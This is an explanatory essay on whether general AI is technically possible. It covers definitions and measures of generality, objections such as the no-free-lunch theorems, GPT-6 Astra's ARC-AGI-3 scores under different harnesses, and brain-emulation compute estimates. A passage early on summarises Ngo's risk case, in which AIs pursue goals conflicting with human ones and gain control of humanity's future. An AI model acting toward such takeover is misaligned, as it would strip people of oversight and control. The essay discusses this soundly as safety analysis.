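# Is general AI technically possible? The argument from narrow to general systems in AGI safety

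## What the argument claims and where it came from

Narrow AI is a system that performs well only on the task, or type of task, it was built or trained to do. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that performs at human level or better across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including ones that are new to it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow because it could not play draughts or hold a conversation. A person who learns chess can also learn Portuguese and how to run a warehouse, and what they learn in one pursuit often helps with the next.

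For most of the history of AI, every system that worked was narrow. In 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, still described AI as able to solve only narrow sets of tasks. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, by Burden and Hernandez-Orallo, similarly described systems that do well at one task or type of task and poorly outside it. General AI did not exist in those years, so anyone who worried about its safety first had to show that it could. The language models of 2026 hold conversations, write programs and explain tax rules with a single set of parameters, so the question now looks much less remote. Their abilities do not settle whether they count as general, or whether the methods behind them will produce fully general AI.

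Newer versions of the argument use terms from machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by programmers. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into an output, such as the next word or a move. Most models today are artificial neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model that determine how it responds, and a large model has many billions of them. Training automatically adjusts the parameters in small steps until the outputs score well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward that the system earns by acting, such as a point for each game it wins. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Compute is the amount of calculation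 needed to train or run a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of these operations per second.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that general AI is possible may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that it is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or mathematics rules out a machine with general intelligence. A stronger claim is that people could find a design for such a machine and afford to run it. The strongest is that existing methods, scaled up or combined, are enough to build one. Anyone who accepts the strongest claim has to accept the other two, but someone can accept the weakest and reject the others.

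A machine can be possible in principle but out of engineers' reach only because it costs too much. The British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, estimated the cost of a simulated brain in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reckoned that a hundred billion dollars might buy a simulation of all the neurons in a brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a hundred million pounds, which is several hundred times less.

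When people mix up these claims, they fail to answer each other's arguments. Suppose one person says that general AI is impossible because language models have stopped improving as they grow, and another replies that it must be possible because the brain is a physical object. Both could have their facts right without yet disagreeing, because the point about language models counts against one existing method, while the point about the brain supports possibility in principle.

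The Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, for example, expected general AI but rejected, or at least doubted, the claim that existing methods would produce it. The institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and "will require new insight", so that faster hardware would not solve it. A sceptic of the current methods could have agreed.

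More recently, a speaker at the World Science Festival argued that the field was already moving away from scaling, meaning adding more data and compute. The speaker said that most of the progress of the last couple of years had come from the "harness", the ordinary program code around a model, such as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. If that is right, it is a good reason to doubt that scaling alone will be enough. But loops and interpreters are existing methods too, so the speaker's evidence is compatible with the strongest claim, as long as that claim allows people to combine methods as well as scale them up.

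Questions about dates and consciousness also get confused with the question of whether general AI is possible. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed published answers to critics and labelled each by topic. Six of his own nine answers are labelled "timelines", and others concern confusions about consciousness or malevolence. A critic can expect general AI in a hundred years, or think that a machine could do every human job without feeling anything, without denying any of the three claims. The answer to the physicist Lawrence Krauss is labelled "power requirements". An objection about power is relevant to whether general AI is possible, but only to the part about whether people could afford to run the machine.

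Surveys of experts have a similar weakness as evidence, because an answer alone does not show the reason behind it. Everitt and colleagues reported that surveys of AI researchers had put the median date for AGI between 2040 and 2061, with individual answers ranging from a few years to never. Someone who answered "never" might believe that machines cannot think, that the cost will always be too high, or that governments will forbid the project.

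### How the question arose

The founders of AI wanted general intelligence from the start. Their proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where the field got its name, was based on the conjecture that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In the decades that followed, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, researchers did not achieve human-like intelligence but did much better with specific tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting.

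Good (1959) observed that most of the effort in AI in the 1950s went into programs that played checkers or proved theorems. He suggested another route, arguing that imitating intelligence does not strictly require understanding it, because someone might copy the structure of the brain without understanding how it works. This early argument that engineers could build general AI removes what looks like the largest obstacle, the lack of a theory of intelligence.

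Good's 1965 essay went further, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, to learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, and to handle ordinary language well enough for its teachers to instruct it quickly. It would also be able to use a conventional computer and a large information-retrieval system. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

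Good got the date wrong, but his description has held up much better. The leading systems of 2026 are very large neural networks that work in ordinary language, learn partly by reinforcement, and use search engines and conventional programs. This match should not count for too much, since Good offered no blueprint and called the essay speculative. Still, the missed date is evidence only about how hard the engineering was.

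Like Good, Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, was too hopeful. In the same year, he predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. When this didn't happen, funders lost patience, and by the 1990s many researchers avoided talking about human-level AI and built their reputations on specific problems such as speech recognition.

The retreat left general intelligence without a name, since "AI" had come to mean the narrow systems. The physicist Mark Gubrud supplied one in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a nanotechnology conference. The paper was mostly about arms races. Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind, such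 as in running a mine or planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious.

Hardly anyone noticed, and the term arose again independently. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, explained why "strong AI" was unsuitable. Its opposite is "weak AI", which is an odd description of Deep Blue, a very strong chess player. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis discussed by John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one, whereas the new term referred only to ability.

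The first organisations concerned with the safety of such machines appeared in the same years. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its mission, which the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes from its tax filings, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such a machine human values would be a hard problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013.

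The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. It closed in April 2024 after a long dispute with its faculty. The institute wrote in its closing statement that AI companies and government agencies had by then taken up questions once studied only at the edge of one philosophy department.

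Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to bring that about. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work. But the book appeared just as machine learning was coming to dominate the field, and much of the earlier safety literature had imagined different kinds of systems. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, set out to rebuild the case because early work had become less relevant to modern machine learning and the newer work was scattered and brief. By 2020, language models had also begun to do tasks for which nobody had specifically trained them, and a new case could build on that.

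### Why the case for risk needs the claim

Ngo divides the case for risk into four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will as a result gain control of humanity's future. Ngo claims there is a significant chance that all of this will happen unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. The first premise requires general AI to be possible, and the other three depend on the first because they are about the same AIs.

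The opening premise does not have to be certain, however. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes a 1970 paper in which Good argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon justified discussing the safeguards, because the effects would be enormous. Everitt and colleagues make the same point by noting that a city may require earthquake-safe buildings even where an earthquake is fairly unlikely. The case for risk still needs a real chance that engineers can build general AI, because a machine that is possible in principle but that nobody could ever design or pay for poses no threat.

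The argument does not strictly need existing methods to be enough to build general AI, but they matter because they determine what safety researchers should study. Ngo intends the case to cover AIs built in very different ways, but concedes that many of its arguments would lose their relevance if the field moved away from machine learning.

No single author has listed every step of the argument that general AI is possible. The list below gives the steps in order, with the claim each one supports.

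1. Human general intelligence is the work of the brain, and the brain is a physical system. (Possible in principle.)
2. A machine could carry out the processes in the brain that matter for intelligent behaviour, or other processes that give the same abilities. (Possible in principle.)
3. Evolution produced the human brain without foresight or understanding, so people who have both should be able to find a design that works. (Reachable by engineers.)
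4. The compute that such a design needs is finite, and people can build and pay for computers that supply it. (Reachable by engineers.)
5. Training on some tasks can give a model ability at other tasks, including new ones. (Reachable with existing methods.)
6. This ability grows with the size of the model, the data and the compute, or people can combine narrow systems so that together they cover what no single one can do. (Reachable with existing methods.)
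7. The growth or the combining can continue until the result performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, so known methods can get there. (Reachable with existing methods.)

People might be able to skip the last two steps with Good's self-improving machine, by building only an AI that is good at AI research and leaving the rest to it.

The steps do not depend on one another as strictly as the numbering suggests. Step 6 contains two routes, and the argument needs only one of them. Steps 5 to 7 could succeed even if step 3 were a poor argument, because engineers who have a working method do not need evidence from evolution that one exists. Different objections also apply to different steps. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds can do things no computer can, which, if true, would refute step 2; David Chalmers is among those who have replied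 to them. The objection that language models still need some missing ingredient applies to steps 5 to 7, and someone who makes it can consistently accept the first four steps, as the Singularity Institute did.

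## What makes a system general, and how generality is measured

The steps above lead to a general machine, so the argument depends on what "general" means. Ngo starts from Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and describes two ways a system can acquire this ability. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no training on them by drawing on its experience of other tasks.

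A collection of narrow systems can match a general one until a new task appears. Suppose a company has a program with 500 modules, each trained for one office job, and an employee who can do the same 500 jobs. When a new job comes up, the company has to collect data and train another module, whereas the employee can start after asking a few questions. Ngo thinks this difference matters most for jobs with little training data, such as running a company.

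He also treats the distinction as a spectrum, along which systems differ in how far they can move from their training before their performance collapses. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It is about as task-based as a system can be, but it still has to generalise a little to beat human opponents, who play in ways it never met in training. At the other end, people who pick up new jobs quickly still get better at them with practice.

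### Is there a threshold?

Some people think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The physicist David Deutsch used the history of computers to argue for a well-known version of this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). An adding machine can only add, but a machine with a small set of basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. Extra operations make it faster without adding to what it can compute, so the jump from a calculator to a universal computer is abrupt. Deutsch believes minds make a similar jump. People can create explanations, and anything with that ability could in principle understand whatever can be understood. If he is right, even an excellent chess program isn't partway to general intelligence.

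The analogy with computers is a good one, but it allows for a spectrum of generality as well as a threshold. Universality concerns what a machine could do with unlimited time and memory. A programmable pocket calculator with unlimited memory could run a modern weather forecast, but it would finish too late for the forecast to be useful. Two universal machines can differ a billionfold in speed, and two universal learners could differ as much in how many examples they need. So there may well be a threshold for what a system could ever learn, and still be a spectrum for what it can learn in a limited time. The case for risk depends on what machines can do in practice, so the spectrum is the more useful picture.

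### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to turn the informal definition into mathematics. They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. Chess fits this description, and so does a maze or a stock market. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

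$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a trillion random digits usually have no description much shorter than themselves. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

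Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because a finite total cannot be divided evenly among infinitely many environments. They choose these particular weights because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, an intelligence test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complex polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58.

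The toy example below shows how the sum works. It compares a specialist that plays perfect chess but does nothing useful elsewhere with a generalist that learns simple patterns fairly well but is terrible at chess. The figures are invented, and real environments would have far longer programs.

| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
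| Find which of two buttons pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 8 | 1/256 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 1/256, or about 0.004. The generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/256, or about 0.275, roughly 70 times as much.

Legg and Hutter reach the same ranking for Deep Blue. They compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. The learner scores higher because it finds some regularity in almost any environment, while Deep Blue finds none outside chess. Their formula measures breadth, with a heavy bias towards simple problems, and does not measure usefulness.

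Nobody can compute the measure exactly. Finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those programs run for a very long time without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop, so a search can find shorter descriptions without ever establishing that it has found the shortest. Legg and Hutter suggest substituting a version of complexity that also counts running time, which a computer can calculate. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) address the problem of turning the definition into a practical test, a problem they describe as "not straightforward".

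A less obvious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but this can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the reference machine in the toy case has chess built in as a one-bit instruction, while the two button games now need 4 and 5 bits. The specialist then scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.12. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

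*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Preferring simple hypotheses is sensible in a world with simple laws, but it is harder to justify as part of the definition of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score on their measure. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might already score higher. The measure is therefore a poor test of whether a machine has reached human level, though the philosophers Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg have used it to argue about whether a narrow system could become general by itself.

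### Breadth, skill and speed of learning

Practical tests use a finite set of tasks, and a total score on them combines two properties that Burden and Hernandez-Orallo separate. Capability is how much a system can do overall, taking difficulty into account. Generality is how evenly its success is spread among tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose a test has a hundred tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. One system solves every task up to level five and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve fifty, but only the first is general in their sense. By this standard, a small child can be more general than Deep Blue despite being far worse at chess.

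François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles discussed below, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that even a broad set of scores may fail to measure intelligence. Developers can make a system skilled at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. If one program needs twenty rounds to become good at a game and another needs twenty million, both get the same mark on a test of skill. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, allowing for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differed from that experience. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles as a public contest, accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

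The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, but in Chollet's terms it has learned nothing, since its makers supplied all the answers in advance. For safety, Legg and Hutter have a point, because a table that worked everywhere would be as powerful as any other machine with the same behaviour. But nobody could build it, because someone would have to foresee every situation and the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. A real system has to handle surprises by learning, so the quantity Chollet measures is likely to matter in practice even to someone who only cares about results.

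The most detailed attempt to compare machines with people is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Using a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of mental testing, the paper divides cognition into ten areas worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points is an AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

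| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is less informative than the scores in the ten areas. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which means learning something on Monday and still knowing it the following week. Because the scores are added, a system could reach 90 points without being able to form lasting memories. A person with that profile would need constant supervision in most jobs. If the scores were multiplied instead, both models would get zero. A total of 57 points also doesn't mean that the work is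 57% done, since the last few areas may be the easiest or the hardest.

The test may also be too human. A machine might do a job well by searching a database of its own notes, without anything like human memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately so that systems can't pass by compensating for a missing one. That is reasonable for deciding whether a machine resembles a person, but compensation seems fair when deciding whether it can do what people do, as long as it works reliably. In August 2026, their website for the definition still listed scores for only these two models, so there is no official total for newer ones.

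Researchers at DeepMind defined levels of AGI. As Todd describes them in *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent AGI" has to beat the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" has to beat 90% of skilled adults. Even the competent level is stricter than a comparison with adults in general, because a machine doing accounts has to beat the typical accountant. In the 2025 update of their paper, the researchers judged that AI had reached the "emerging" level but not the competent one.

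Psychologists use "general" in another sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. On four benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, well above the 40–60% typical for people. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models specifically to reason, the figure was 64%.

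This could mean models are becoming more specialised even while they improve at everything. But the 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four, and Krakauer calls the conclusions provisional. Newer models also beat older ones at almost everything, which raises all the correlations whether or not a common ability underlies them.

### The objection that nothing is general

All of these measures assume that a system could have general intelligence. Critics sometimes deny this by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. Roughly, these theorems show that no learning or search method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

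A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose each day is either sunny or wet, and a forecaster sees two days and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. A sensible forecaster predicts that the third day will be like the second, and is right in four of them: sun-sun-sun, wet-sun-sun, sun-wet-wet and wet-wet-wet. A perverse forecaster who always predicts a change is right in the other four. Any other rule is also right in four, because each pair of opening days has one sunny continuation and one wet one, and the forecaster must choose between them. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the first two days carry no information about the third, so no forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to be right more than half the time.

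In the real world, the sequences are not equally likely, because weather persists. Suppose that each of the two unchanging sequences has a probability of 1/4 and each of the other six has a probability of 1/12. The sensible forecaster is now right 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3 of the time, and the perverse one only 1/3.

The assumption looks even stranger in larger examples. A picture of ten by ten black or white squares can take about 10³⁰ forms, and nearly all of them look like the static on an untuned television. Averaging over all possible problems gives almost all the weight to worlds like that. In the actual world, objects have edges and the laws of physics stay the same from one day to the next. A learner that exploits such regularities can do well at a huge variety of real tasks, though it will do badly in hypothetical worlds without them. Legg and Hutter give essentially this answer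 to a critic who had used the theorem against them, arguing that it does not apply because their weights favour simple environments.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a better version of the objection in December 2025. He said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people seem general to themselves because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to see.

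LeCun backed this up with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, every yes-or-no question about what the eye sees at one moment is a rule that assigns an answer to each pattern of a million bits. There are 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 such rules. LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits can describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can implement at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10¹⁵ rules. The first exponent has over 300,000 digits and the second has 16, so humans can perform almost none of the possible visual tasks.

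Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that humans invented chess and built jumbo jets even though they evolved to hunt and gather. LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about vocabulary. He objects to using "general" to mean "human-level", and he thinks that what a system could learn with unlimited resources is a poor guide to what it can learn efficiently.

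LeCun's arithmetic is right, but almost all of the rules he counts are patternless, such as answering yes or no to each possible image by a separate coin toss, and no animal or engineer has any use for them. He is also right, against Hassabis, about efficiency: a pocket calculator that could in principle compute anything would still be too slow to forecast the weather. These points refute the careless idea that a general system must be able to do anything at all, but they don't count against general AI in the sense of a system that performs at human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Humans meet that standard however specialised they are, and LeCun himself expects machines to surpass them eventually.

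In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers makes part of the argument without any notion of general intelligence. He starts with a self-amplifying capacity G, which need not be intelligence. A system with more G is correspondingly better at creating systems with still more G. Skill at designing AI might be an example. He also needs a second capacity H, which can be anything people care about, such as scientific ability, and which rises when G rises by enough. If people can build a machine with slightly more G than they have, that machine can build one with still more, and so on, and H rises along the way.

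This restatement requires someone to show that such a pair of capacities exists. A machine could become ever better at designing AI without improving at diplomacy, for example, in which case diplomacy would not be an H. But how abilities correlate is a factual question, which makes it a better subject for argument than the meaning of a word.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satirical 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage and colleagues, mocks the demand for a definition. It gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since people differ in height, weight and girth and there is no agreed way to combine these. But a cargo ship exceeds a person on every dimension, so it is larger however they are combined. A machine that is far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in memory is a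 harder case, because whether it surpasses people overall can depend on the definition.

### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

This became a practical issue on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to judge whether this model was AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Before that, the term had legal consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

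Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang didn't define AGI, but also accuses Marcus of changing the criteria for it. Marcus is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but in this debate he used a different list of ten requirements, some of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

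The best evidence on this comes from ARC-AGI, the series of tests that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper. Its puzzles need very little background knowledge, so a system can't do well just by having read a lot. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% in the 2025 contest on the second version, which drew 1,455 teams. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and reach it. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%, according to *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026).

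Less than six months later, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two such programs, called harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model keep notes throughout a game, but the model has to decide what to write down. The other harness is an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense the record when it gets long. In the table below, reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

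| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the last row, where Astra, with the adapter and no reasoning effort, beat its best result in the standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects a comparison it had helped to spread, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

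The adapter gives Astra continuity between moves. It contains no information about the games and would presumably not help a model that could not work out the rules. In the standard harness, Astra is like a person who forgets everything between moves except what is in a notebook, and who will lose track if the notes are bad. Most people would also do worse under those conditions. The 37-point gap therefore looks like a weakness in keeping track of things, which fits the low memory scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave earlier models. The adapter helps within a game, but these results don't show that Astra can remember its lessons months later.

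So a score for generality measures a model together with its software. ARC Prize now reports both figures. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the adapter result is more relevant to whether engineers can build a general system, since they can build the adapter too. Software written for these particular games would instead be a return to the task-based approach, in which a programmer does the generalising for the machine.

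Astra also did well by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

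However, action counts measure only the experience a player gains during the test. Chollet's definition also accounts for prior experience, and the counts don't show how much practice on similar games Astra's training included. People also arrive with years of experience, often including video games, so it is hard to make this comparison fair to either side. Cost is easier to compare. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, while the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

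ARC Prize calls the result a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and most human work has neither property. The result shows that Astra can handle new tasks at human level within one family of tasks. General AI also requires breadth, and even a near-perfect score on a single benchmark is weak evidence of that.

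## The brain as evidence that a machine can have general intelligence

Whether or not GPT-6 Astra counts as general AI, one physical system with general intelligence has existed for a long time: the human brain. If engineers could reproduce the relevant workings of a brain in a machine, they would have general AI without needing to settle what intelligence is. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set this out as an argument with three premises:

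1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless something prevents it. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. A nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead could prevent it by stopping people from using an ability they have. His argument relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of a particular accountant would have to reason and talk like someone with that training and history, but it would not have to produce the exact words the accountant would have said at a given moment.

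Chalmers calls something a machine if its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. Someone who denies this has to hold that a non-physical mind changes what neurons do, and that nobody could reproduce its influence artificially. Believing that consciousness is non-physical is not enough, because if experience merely accompanies the activity of neurons, an emulation that copies the activity will behave the same way whether or not it has experiences. If a non-physical mind did influence neurons, some of them should fire in ways that their inputs and chemistry cannot explain, and neuroscientists have not found any that do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

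He supports the second premise with two arguments. First, computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so they can simulate anything that consists of such processes. Second, scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no sign of a limit. The first argument shows at most that emulation is possible in principle, since the simulation might need more computers than the Earth could hold, so only the second suggests that engineers will achieve it.

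*Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opens a journal issue of replies to Chalmers, reports that several commentators rejected this premise. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain does not compute, and that replacing its neurons with artificial ones makes sense logically but not in reality. Francis Heylighen, an AI researcher, objected that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. That looks like a reason to give an emulation a real or simulated body and environment. Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher, denied that anyone can simulate microphysics arbitrarily closely. He may be right, but this matters only if intelligence depends on the finest details. Brains keep working through fevers, glasses of wine and the steady death of cells, all of which rearrange enormous numbers of molecules, so most of those details probably don't matter.

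The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation behaves like the brain it copies. People who deny it, as John Searle did, use "intelligence" to mean more than behaviour.

### How much compute a brain needs

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power a brain emulation would need. The estimate depends on how much detail the emulation has to include. The table below compares their estimates for four of the levels of detail they considered with El Capitan, an American supercomputer that ran at about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS in a standard test in 2025.

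| What the emulation keeps track of | FLOPS needed | Equivalent in El Capitans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified neurons and the signals they send | 10¹⁸ | 0.6 |
| Electrical currents in each part of each neuron | 10²² | 5,600 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10²⁵ | 5.6 million |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |

The consensus at the workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's report was that one of the first three levels would probably be enough. The computing power these levels require differs by a factor of ten million. If simplified neurons are enough, a suitable computer already exists, but if the emulation has to follow the chemistry, nobody will be able to afford it for a long time. Simulating every molecule, as the argument from microphysics suggests, is infeasible on any computer that engineers can foresee.

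In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much compute a machine would need to do the brain's tasks equally well, given the right software, without necessarily copying how the brain does them. One of his methods starts with the brain's synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. There are roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to replace each signal, it would need to perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second (FLOPS). After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would be enough, and gave a probability of under 10% that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

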